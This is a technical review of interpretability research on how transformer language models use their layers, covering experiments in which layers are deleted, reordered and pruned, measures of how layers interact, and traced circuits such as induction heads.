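The uneven damage led Lad and colleagues to propose that models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention heads favour nearby tokens, and the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context, such as a word's meaning in its sentence | Probes for word meaning improve towards the middle layers, while logit-lens predictions remain uncertain |
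| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | From about halfway, more neurons raise the probability of particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates and features that are no longer needed | In the last layers, neurons that lower tokens' probabilities outnumber those that raise them |

For the third stage, they tested whether several neurons contribute to the same prediction. They trained probes to tell from the activity of 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons, which raise tokens' probabilities, did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model itself. If many components support the same prediction, removing one layer won't necessarily change it. For the fourth stage, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second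 half of the model made its final predictions more certain.

Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis. They say that the boundaries are approximate, that a layer may belong to more than one stage, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. A linear probe's accuracy at telling whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. A monitor that uses such information would work best in the middle layers, where deleting a layer also does little harm, so a layer may be useful to monitor even if the model can do without it.

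### Reordering the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes, mostly to the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They left the first and last few layers in place and skipped, reversed, shuffled or otherwise rearranged the middle layers, without retraining. Performance declined gradually in most cases. Shuffling the middle layers did less harm than reversing them, and both did less harm than skipping them. Replacing them all with copies of the central layer did by far the most harm, and scores soon fell to chance.

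Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent information in the same way but perform different functions. The result from running one layer many times is weaker evidence of different functions than it looks, because the repetition could also overload the stream with similar writes.

Reversing the block disrupts links between its layers, both near and distant. But each middle layer can still use the early layers' output, and the final layers still receive the output of every middle layer. The gradual decline suggests that these remaining links, some of which span much of the model, are enough for many predictions.

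In another experiment, Sun and colleagues gave all the middle layers the same input and averaged their outputs. This resembles the cleaner test described above, but averaging also divides each write by the number of layers. The model performed better than when the middle layers were skipped, but worse than when their order was reversed. Feeding the average back through the same layers several times helped, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues had predicted an improvement, reasoning that some layers may contribute only after others have prepared their input. Another possible explanation is that the extra rounds restored the writes to their normal total size, which would account for the proportionality.

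Nearly all these changes hurt mathematical and abstract reasoning the most. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, running the layers in parallel did not cause the gradual decline seen on the other tests.

### Why arithmetic breaks before multiple-choice scores

Developers prune models, permanently removing layers, to make them cheaper to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of layers whose input and output states pointed in the most similar directions, then "healed" the model with a little further training. They expected deep layers to be the easiest to remove, because states change slowly there and fewer later layers receive the altered input. The most similar states were indeed usually in the deeper layers, though not at the last one.

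They tested models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects. Scores barely changed until they had removed about 20% of the layers in Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45 to 55% in Llama 2 models. Scores then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. Extra training after the removal, called healing, improved scores only modestly, so it does not explain most of the robustness. But the healed models' next-token loss rose steadily as layers were removed, even where MMLU scores were flat. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks highest, so a model can get worse without its score changing.

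Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning harmed performance on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, so the format alone does not guarantee robustness to pruning.

Later studies found that mathematics depends heavily on certain single layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed each layer in turn from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, cut mathematics scores by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops from removing any one layer were 10 to 30%. The critical layers were the same in the original models and in versions with three kinds of further training. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently and set out a reading-speed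 problem correctly, but gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300.

Part of the gap could come from the length of the answers. If an altered model has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each token, and errors are independent, it will complete a 200-token solution only 13% of the time. On a multiple-choice question, it has only one chance to fail. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) showed that length isn't the whole explanation. They asked for the one-digit answer to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, which takes only one token to produce, and removing single layers near the middle of Llama still substantially reduced accuracy.

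The same study found that deleting certain single layers sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on a programming test but had little effect on summarisation. Removing layer 23 from Qwen also left far more unbalanced parentheses in its code, so that layer is not used only for arithmetic. Removing 25% of the layers from three models reduced their average accuracy on the one-digit problems from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning on answers from the intact models raised it only to 51.1%. For GSM8K, the team fine-tuned the pruned models on the test's own training problems, and Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Shrestha and colleagues had a small training budget, so they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

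Deleting layers does not always make accuracy on mathematics collapse. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, fell by at most 0.06 when early layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B. More layers mattered for MathQA than for HellaSwag, but the drops were far smaller than those Nepal and colleagues found when the same model had to write out its solutions.

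Deleting layers seems to harm long solutions most. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned two models trained to reason at length before answering. Removing two or three layers from Qwen3-8B made it much less accurate, and extra thinking time no longer helped much. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of removing just one layer. Its introduction reports that performance collapsed on a set of competition problems, but its main results section says the model largely retained its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. Removing a single layer badly impaired the other model, s1.1-7B, which sometimes repeated the same deduction over and over. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples improved the pruned Qwen3-8B but did not restore its original performance.

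### Robustness is not locality

Later layers may compensate for a deleted layer, which researchers call self-repair. Lad and colleagues mention it as a possible cause of the robustness they found but did not measure it separately. Suppose layer 3 adds 5 units of support for the correct token, and layer 20 adds whatever is needed to bring the total up to 5. Normally, layer 20 adds nothing. If we delete layer 3, layer 20 adds 5 and the output stays the same. Layer 20's write changes from 0 to 5, so the interaction term between the two layers is large. In this case, layer 3 looks dispensable because of a long-range link that spans 17 layers.

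Average agreement can also hide damage to rare computations. If a chain of layers is needed for only 1% of tokens, breaking it can ruin all of those predictions while overall agreement stays at 99%. The arithmetic results show that this is a practical concern, since models that still write fluently can lose the ability to multiply. Behaviour that a safety monitor has to catch may be just as rare in ordinary text, so high average agreement gives little assurance about the computations behind that behaviour.

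A skipped layer may also have nothing to do with the link in question, like layers 2 to 9 in the ten-layer example. In that case, we would expect a model that relies on long-range links to be robust to the skip.

Robustness to deleting and swapping layers counts against one strong form of locality, a fixed chain in which every layer needs the previous layer's output. VGG is such a chain, and deleting any of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance. In transformers, most predictions change only when the first layer or, in some models, the last few are affected. For most tokens, the middle layers therefore cannot form a chain in which every step is indispensable. The results are still consistent with local processing that has spare capacity, with layers that work in parallel, and with direct links between distant layers.

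The critical layers for arithmetic are closer to links in a chain, since the model cannot calculate reliably without them. But deleting layer 23 of Qwen shows only that later steps need its output, not whether layer 23 used something that layer 22 had just written or something that had been in the residual stream since layer 5.

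## Measuring how one layer's work depends on another's

To learn what a layer relies on, researchers remove what an earlier layer adds to the residual stream and measure how much the later layer's addition changes. Two studies have done this across whole models. One tested pairs of layers at every distance and found that layers in the first half strongly affect later ones, sometimes directly across many layers, while layers in the second half have little effect on one another. The other tested groups of up to six neighbouring layers and found that training makes neighbours depend on one another much more. Neither tested groups of layers that are far apart, and later work has only partly done so.

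### Skipping one layer and measuring the rest

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts ran a prompt through a model and recorded every layer's write. They then ran it again without layer s and computed, for each later layer l,

relative change = ‖w_l − w′_l‖ / ‖w_l‖,

where w_l is the layer's normal write, w′_l is its write in the altered run, and the bars stand for length. If a write changes from (3, 4) to (3, 0), the difference has length 4 and the original has length 5, so the relative change is 0.8. For each pair of layers they kept the largest value across all tokens and prompts, because a model might use some layers only rarely. A low result therefore means that no token they tested showed a strong dependence, but a high result could come from a single token.

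Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten GSM8K problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers wrote. Skipping one in the second half changed those writes much less but affected the model's predictions about as much.

These results are compatible if late layers work in parallel. Suppose layers 60 and 70 each add 2 units of support for the correct token, whatever the other does. Removing layer 60 doesn't change what layer 70 writes, so the relative change in layer 70's output is zero. But the token's support from the two layers falls from 4 units to 2, because the model's output depends on their sum.

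Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a layer's work at earlier tokens affects later ones. They skipped a layer at every position up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect only on positions after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Logit-lens predictions began to converge on the model's final predictions at about the depth where this influence faded. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that the model will reuse.

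Part of the contrast between the two halves comes from the size of the writes. The residual stream grows as layers add to it, and around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B the writes become much smaller relative to the stream. Since later layers normalise their input, removing one of these small writes barely changes what they receive. The second half does have weak influence, but this doesn't show that the same content would have little effect on later layers if a layer wrote it more strongly.

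The pattern also held in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and less clearly in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. But in Qwen 3 32B, layers before about layer 40 seemed to make little use of what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens, and after that all the earlier work seemed to matter. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* applied the same measure to Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models and found that the middle layers had the largest effects on later ones. Each study used ten GSM8K problems, so the results cover only a small amount of school mathematics.

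### Direct links between distant layers

Csordás and colleagues isolated direct effects with the narrower test from the first section, which removes layer s's write from the input of only one later layer. They repeated this for every pair of layers and plotted the results as a map, where bright spots mark strong direct effects.

The bright spots were sparse, and the layers they linked were not necessarily close together. Some spots remained when the test covered only future tokens, which suggests mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. In Qwen 3 32B, a single layer used information written by many earlier layers and moved most of it to later tokens. Comparing only neighbouring layers would miss nearly all of that layer's sources.

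This is direct evidence against a strict form of functional locality. It doesn't show how common long-range links are in ordinary text, because each spot on the maps records the largest effect on a small set of problems. The maps also don't show how much of the total dependence comes from near or distant layers. The test gives the later layer an artificial input, because it removes the earlier layer's write after the layers in between have already responded to it.

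### Do harder problems use more depth?

If a model solved a problem in steps and each step needed the previous result, longer problems should make more use of later layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score,

depth score = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l is layer l's average effect on later writes at future tokens. If three layers have effects of 6, 3 and 1, the score is (6 + 6 + 3)/10 = 1.5. If the effects are 1, 3 and 6, it rises to 2.5. They computed the score for mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty, and for factual questions that required different numbers of steps, using 20 examples at each level. It did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. In individual arithmetic problems run through Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens stayed important until about the middle of the model, whichever step they belonged to.

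Small models that the team trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the transformer architecture doesn't rule this out. But the team examined only four examples by hand.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the main measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and on versions trained to reason at length before answering. The models did not consistently use more of their depth on harder problems or after training for long reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that long-reasoning models improve by writing more, not by doing deeper computation at each token. But their estimates of "effective depth" vary with the definition. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on GSM8K, the estimate was 69% of the layers by the direction of the writes, 88% by the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction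 and 96% by the logit lens's top five tokens. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the divergence measure gave 7% on GSM8K but 75% and 89% on two other tests. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) got a different answer from a more controlled test. They gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. The answer was always a single token, and models had to combine two to ten relationships to find it. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also copied states between versions of a story that differed in one relationship, to see at which layers that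 information reached the final token. Models generally spread this transfer over more layers when the chain of relationships was longer. Fine-tuning on the task made the effects clearer, but Curth and colleagues call the evidence in pretrained models limited.

Averaging may explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which are easy to predict even when the problem is hard. Gupta and colleagues report that models finish easier subtasks, such as identifying the valid answer options, in shallower layers. These results make it unsafe to assume that a model uses the same depth for every problem, but they don't show which layers depend on which.

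### Effects that need several layers at once

Pairwise tests can miss a computation that needs three layers. Kim and Lim extend the two-layer interaction term to any set T of k layers. Let F^S(h) be the state that results from starting at h and running only the layers in S, in their usual order. Then

U_T(h) = Σ_(S ⊆ T) (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F^S(h),

where the sum covers every subset of T, including the empty one, for which F is just h. For layers 1, 2 and 3 this becomes

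U_123 = F^123 − (F^12 + F^13 + F^23) + (F^1 + F^2 + F^3) − h.

The formula starts with the result of all three layers and subtracts the result of each pair. These subtractions remove each layer's individual effect too many times, so the formula adds those effects back and then corrects for the starting state. The remainder is the part of the result that no single layer or pair accounts for.

Suppose the state is (0, 0, 0). Layer 1 always writes (1, 0, 0) and layer 2 always writes (0, 1, 0). Layer 3 adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1, replaces a negative result with zero and writes the answer into the third place. It writes 1 only if both other layers have run. The formula gives

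U_123 = (1, 1, 1) − [(1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0)] + [(1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0)] − (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1).

From this starting state, all three pairwise interaction terms are zero, so a test that took two layers at a time would find nothing.

The result changes if layer 3 follows another rule. The next table shows what layer 3 writes into the third place, depending on which earlier layers have run. If neither earlier layer has run, layer 3 writes 0 under every rule.

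| Layer 3's rule | After layer 1 only | After layer 2 only | After both | Three-layer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum minus 1, never below 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Sum, never above 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |

If layer 3 writes the sum of the two earlier layers' outputs, it depends on each layer separately and the three-layer term is zero. If it caps the sum at 1, either earlier layer is enough and the term is −1. Kim and Lim measure the term's length, which is 1 both when layer 3 needs both earlier layers and when either is enough. A large value can therefore indicate redundancy as well as a chain of necessary steps.

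To compare models, they divide the length of U_T by the length of the last layer's write when all the earlier layers in the group have run. They call this ratio coordination. As in the two-layer case, it can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the write.

### How training changes coordination

Kim and Lim measured groups of two to six neighbouring layers in seven models, using Wikipedia text. The table compares the last checkpoint they measured with the earliest, which for the Pythia models is the untrained network. The final column shows the effect of deleting the three-layer component.

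| Model | Two layers, early → late | Six layers, early → late | Perplexity multiplied by: component / random direction (three layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.98 | 8.2 / 2.8 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 1.38 | 5.7 / 3.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.02 → 1.23 | 52.5 / 3.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.02 → 0.81 | 21.6 / 1.24 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 | 809 / 2.0 |
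| OLMo-1B | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.07 → 1.08 | 2.5 / 1.9 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.03 → 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.05 |

Coordination rose in every model and for every group size. In Pythia-1.4B, it stayed near its starting level until the model had processed about 2.1 billion tokens, then climbed. The number of layers never changed, so the architecture alone can't explain the increase.

The values for different group sizes are not directly comparable. For six layers, U_T combines 32 versions of the last layer's write, half of them with a minus sign. If those versions were unrelated vectors of equal length, U_T would be about √32, or 5.7, times as long as one of them. So Pythia-6.9B's higher value for six layers (1.40) than for two (0.54) doesn't show that it relies more on groups of six than on pairs. The measure also doesn't correct for the size of the earlier layers' writes. If these grow during training,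 removing them changes the last layer's input more, which could raise coordination even if that layer responds to its input as before.

To test whether the components matter, Kim and Lim subtracted U_T from the stream just after the last layer of the group and ran the remaining layers. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting the component did more harm than the control in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-6.9B, subtracting the three-layer component multiplied perplexity by 809, while subtracting the random vector doubled it.

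The margins vary widely, however. In Amber-7B, deleting the four-layer component multiplied perplexity by 1.1, and the control deletion multiplied it by 1.04. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the six-layer component multiplied perplexity by 1,253, but the control multiplied it by 898, so much of the damage came from the size of the deletion. The factors for Pythia-6.9B were 6.6 for two layers, 809 for three and 63 for four, which suggests that a few groups or tokens may have an outsized effect.

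A random direction is also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly orthogonal to most of what later layers read, whereas U_T is built from possible writes of a real layer. Subtracting a piece of an ordinary write with the same length would be a stricter test. The experiment shows that later layers are sensitive to these components, but not that the components matter because they are the product of several layers.

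Leaving layers out also creates states that never occur in normal use. Layers 15 to 19 normally all contribute to the state that layer 20 receives. If two of them are missing, layer 20 may write something different because the combination is unusual, even if it makes little use of what those two normally supply. Kim and Lim acknowledge this problem, which applies equally to Csordás and colleagues' skipping experiments.

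### Similarity and coordination as guides to removal

Engineers who prune models often look for layers with similar states. Kim and Lim compared their measure of coordination with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is high when tokens close together at one layer are also close together at the other. Pairs of layers with more similar states tended to interact less. Kim and Lim then chose a block of two, three or four consecutive layers to remove, taking either the block with the least coordination or the one with the most similarity.

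In the Pythia models, the two choices usually did comparable damage. In Amber-7B, similarity predicted the damage poorly. Removing the blocks it rated safest to remove raised perplexity from 11.0 to between 32.1 and 55.7, while removing those it rated riskiest raised it only to between 25.7 and 34.8. Coordination scores ranked Amber's blocks roughly by how much damage removing them did, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.57.

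But coordination failed elsewhere. In Pythia-1B, removing the pair of layers with the safest coordination score raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing the pair with the riskiest score raised it only to 90.6. In Kim and Lim's 21 comparisons, coordination ranked the blocks more accurately than similarity in 12, but removing the block chosen by similarity did less damage in 14. Coordination can fail partly because deleting a layer can do great harm even if that layer doesn't interact with the others, as the previous section showed.

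### Where the two studies agree and what they leave out

Both studies find that dependence between layers varies with depth. Csordás and colleagues found most of this dependence in the first half of the model. In Pythia-410M, Kim and Lim found that coordination became concentrated in a band of early layers just after the start. Beyond this, the results are hard to compare because the studies used different models, and one recorded the largest effect across a few mathematics problems while the other averaged over Wikipedia text.

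Csordás and colleagues measured distant layers only in pairs, while Kim and Lim measured larger groups of consecutive layers, so that the shortened runs would skip no layers between members of a group. Only 27 of the 906,192 possible groups of six layers in a 32-layer model are consecutive. In the ten-layer example from the first section, Kim and Lim would test no group containing both layer 1 and layer 10, the only two that matter. Their correlations between similarity and coordination cover all pairs of layers, but don't show how coordination changes with distance.

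### Removing near and distant layers together

Another approach is to measure the model's loss, its average prediction error, in place of the writes. If c(i) is the increase in loss from removing layer i, the interaction between two layers is

c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j).

A positive value means that removing both layers does more harm than we would predict from removing each one separately, which happens when each layer can partly do the other's work. If the layers form a chain, the value is negative, because removing either layer already makes the other useless.

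Positive and negative interactions can both occur within a few layers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) removed MLPs that GPT-2 small uses to compare numbers and measured how far the model's preference for the right answers fell. It fell by 0.374 without MLP1, by 0.517 without MLP2, and by 1.107 without both. The last figure is 0.216 more than the sum of the first two, so the two MLPs' functions overlap. But MLP0 interacted negatively with each of the next three MLPs. Removing it along with any one of them had less effect than the sum of the separate removals, as would happen if the later MLP relied on MLP0's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found an even larger overlap among eleven attention heads in the same model, some of which serve as backups for others. Removing all eleven had an effect of 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects.

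Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, ran the broadest test of how interaction changes with distance. They divided four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters into groups, mostly of two layers, and removed every combination of up to six groups (four in the largest model). They evaluated about 53,000 altered models, including versions they had tried to repair. For most groups, the interaction was positive and faded with distance. It fell to about 37% of its value every 2.9 layers in Gemma-3-4B and every 6.4 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and was close to zero beyond about ten layers.

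This is some of the best evidence for functional locality, because it covers distant layers and combinations of more than two groups. It also partly addresses the objection about unnatural states, since the interaction remained when Su and colleagues replaced each missing layer's write with its average. However, a simple formula could reproduce much of the interaction. At the heaviest level of removal, replacing each run of missing layers with one fitted linear map reduced the interaction's share of the loss increase from 57% to 28% in Llama and from 66% to 52% in Gemma.

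However, Su and colleagues excluded the most important groups when they measured how interaction fades with distance. Each model had three to five of these groups, usually near the start, and removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Pairs of these groups had large negative interactions, which Su and colleagues attribute to the model having already failed after the first removal, but a chain of dependent groups would also produce negative interactions. Long-range links that start in the earliest layers could therefore be strong without affecting the result. An average near zero could also hide positive and negative interactions that cancel, or links that matter for only a few tokens.

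In *Accordion*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) also found that neighbouring layers interacted most strongly, but with the opposite sign. Their 24-layer model can run layers 7 to 18 twice, and they removed what selected layers wrote on the second run. Removing the second writes of layers 7, 8 and 9 together did only 33% of the harm predicted by adding up their separate effects. For other sets of three neighbours, the figure was between 15% and 29%. For sets spread over nine layers, such as 8, 12 and 16, it was between 96% and 103%, so those effects were roughly additive. Results for pairs were less regular, with 47% for layers 10 and 11 but 97% for layers 9 and 10.

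The negative sign may arise because a layer's second write is useful only if the next layer's second write follows it, or because the mismatch when one is missing does more harm than the loss of both. Training with some of the later repeats switched off may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues removed extra writes rather than whole layers, so their results don't contradict those of Su and colleagues. In both studies, effects begin to add up at a distance much shorter than the model's full depth.

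### Connections that the weights allow

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for possible links without running the model on any text. For a component that writes with matrix W and a later one that reads with matrix R, Wang computes

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where the bars give a matrix's overall size. C is zero if the later component can't read anything the earlier one writes, and higher if the strongest writing and reading directions coincide.

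Wang compared each connection between attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with others of the same length. Of 28,512 possible connections, 1,051 were unusually strong for their length. Their median length was five layers, compared with four for all possible connections, and the proportion that were unusually strong roughly doubled with distance. Wang concludes that attention heads communicate over long ranges, but this comparison does not show that distant heads are more strongly coupled than neighbours. When Wang compared connections with chance instead, many of the stronger ones ran from heads in layers 2 to 6 to heads one to three layers later, though there were also long ones, such as those from the first layer to the last two.

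The weights therefore allow both short and long connections. Whether a model uses them depends on the input, as the two-layer example in the first section showed. Wang tested this for one group of 30 heads by holding their outputs fixed, which removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random text. Holding random sets of heads fixed, with the same size and distribution across layers, removed a median of 1.9%. This group, like all the others Wang identified, spans at least eight of the 12 layers.

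### How much of the network a prediction needs

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how small a part of a model can reproduce its predictions. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the states of each token and whose edges are the operations between them. An edge can be what one attention head moves from one token to another, what an MLP writes, or the part of the residual stream that passes through unchanged. For a 100-token text, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges.

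Kervadec and colleagues' method, s-Trace, starts at the last token's final state and works backwards. It scores each incoming edge by its size relative to the others entering the same node, and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge available until it reaches a chosen limit. The researchers then set all the other edges to zero and compared the predictions with those of the full model. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 short texts from Wikipedia.

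The error fell quickly as the subgraph grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges, and about 0.1% was enough to recover the most likely token. In Qwen3-14B, about 80% of the edges in this small subgraph came from early and early-middle layers. At 1%, the subgraph reproduced 40 to 60% of the probability that the full model assigned. Beyond 1%, each additional edge contributed little, and more of the new edges were attention edges in later layers. Less certain predictions required larger subgraphs, although the correlation was modest, averaging 0.22.

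This agrees with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that late layers mostly refine a prediction. It also suggests that many early writes reach the output without depending much on the layers in between. But part of the early layers' share may come from the structure of the graph. Only the last token's state matters at the top of the model, while further down the search can include the states of many tokens, so it has more early edges to choose from.

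Scoring edges by size is also crude, because a small write can be decisive and a large one can be irrelevant or cancel another. Setting edges to zero also creates unnatural states, though Kervadec and colleagues got similar results with a gentler way of removing attention edges. Because the method selects edges by size, it can include a write from layer 5 in the subgraph without establishing whether layer 6, layer 30 or only the final unembedding uses it.

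## Traced circuits that join distant layers

The surveys in the previous section measured how strongly layers depend on one another, but mostly didn't identify what passes between them. Researchers who trace circuits start from a single behaviour, find the components that produce it, and work out which of them use the outputs of others. In the best-studied cases, many components use the outputs of components several layers earlier.

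### Patching components and paths

The basic tool is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, then inserts one component's output from the second run into the first. If the answer changes, the component's output affects it. But all the later components recompute after the change, so the result doesn't show which of them used that output.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which limits the change to one reader. To test whether head A feeds head B, they:

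1. ran the original prompt and an altered prompt, and recorded every head's output on both;
2. ran the original prompt again with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except A, which got its output from the altered prompt, and recorded what B would now receive;
3. ran the original prompt a last time, gave B that recorded input, let everything after B recompute, and measured the change in the answer.

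The altered input can enter B through its query or key, changing which tokens B attends to, or through its value, changing what B moves. The MLPs between A and B recompute in step 2, so a "direct" path here can pass through those MLPs but not through another attention head. This makes path patching a looser test than removing one layer's write from the input of a single later layer.

Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so it can feed any head in any later layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 9,504 possible pairs of heads in different layers. Only a sixth of these pairs are in neighbouring layers.

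### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a document mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", they raise the probability of "Lovelace". This takes two heads. At the token "Lovelace", a previous-token head attends to the token before it and records that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with that record, "Lovelace", and copies it. The induction head's keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote, so the two can't be in the same layer. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

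An induction head must be at least one layer after the previous-token head that feeds it, but the mechanism sets no upper limit on the gap. In GPT-2 small (layers 0 to 11), Wang and colleagues found previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 feeding induction heads in layers 5 and 6, so the gaps range from one layer to four.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major part in large models' general ability to learn from their prompts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this for one artificial task, in which models had to learn the structure of token sequences. Switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

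However, a handful of heads rarely accounts for the whole behaviour. Wang, whose map of GPT-2's weights appeared in the previous section, fixed the outputs of the five strongest induction heads at their averages. This removed 60.8% of GPT-2 small's ability to copy repeated text, but only 4.7% of GPT-2 medium's. Fixing a group of 47 heads that included those five removed 93.4% in the medium model. Other heads evidently do the same work, so a two-head diagram shows the type of mechanism but not all the heads involved.

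### The indirect-object circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find out how. They built prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. They also made altered prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones.

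The table lists the main groups of heads they found. In each label, the layer comes before the dot and the head after it.

| Group | Heads | What they do | Layers to the heads they feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first and write its position | 4 to 8, to S-inhibition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before | 1 to 4, to induction |
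| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that record to write the first one's position | 1 to 3, to S-inhibition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, fetch this information and steer the name movers away from "John" | 1 to 3, to name movers |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary" | Straight to the output |

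If each head feeds every head in its target group, these groups contain 32 links, only seven of which join neighbouring layers. Comparing each layer only with the next would miss the other 25. Most of the gaps are still short, except for those from head 0.1, whose output the S-inhibition heads read seven or eight layers later.

The full circuit has 26 heads, including three that do some of these jobs less cleanly, two that lower the right answer's logit, and eight backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backups took over. This kind of self-repair makes layer deletion hard to interpret.

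The circuit alone, with every other head held at its average, reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John.

But the circuit failed the hardest of their tests, which compared it with the full model after removing the same heads from both. A worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The account also leaves out the MLPs. The model could still do the task after losing any one MLP other than the first, but not after losing all the later ones together.

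### Narrow channels between heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) investigates what carries these signals in GPT-2 small, where a state has 768 dimensions and each head writes to a subspace of at most 64. The paper splits each head's weights into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and calculates how well each component's output lines up with what a later head reads.

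Scores for whole heads were mostly noise, and heads known to communicate didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. This calls for caution about maps built from whole heads, although Wang's map did rank head 4.11 as the strongest writer into the keys of every induction head. Scores for single components were much clearer. One component of head 8.6 matched name mover 9.9 far better than the other 63, scoring five standard deviations above the average. Head 3.0 communicated with head 7.9, four layers later, mainly through two components.

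Deleting the best-matched component of one S-inhibition head cut the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, except for head 7.3, where it had little effect. Scaling a single component up or down was enough to switch the name mover's attention between the first and second names, whatever the names were, so the signal carries a position in the text, not a name.

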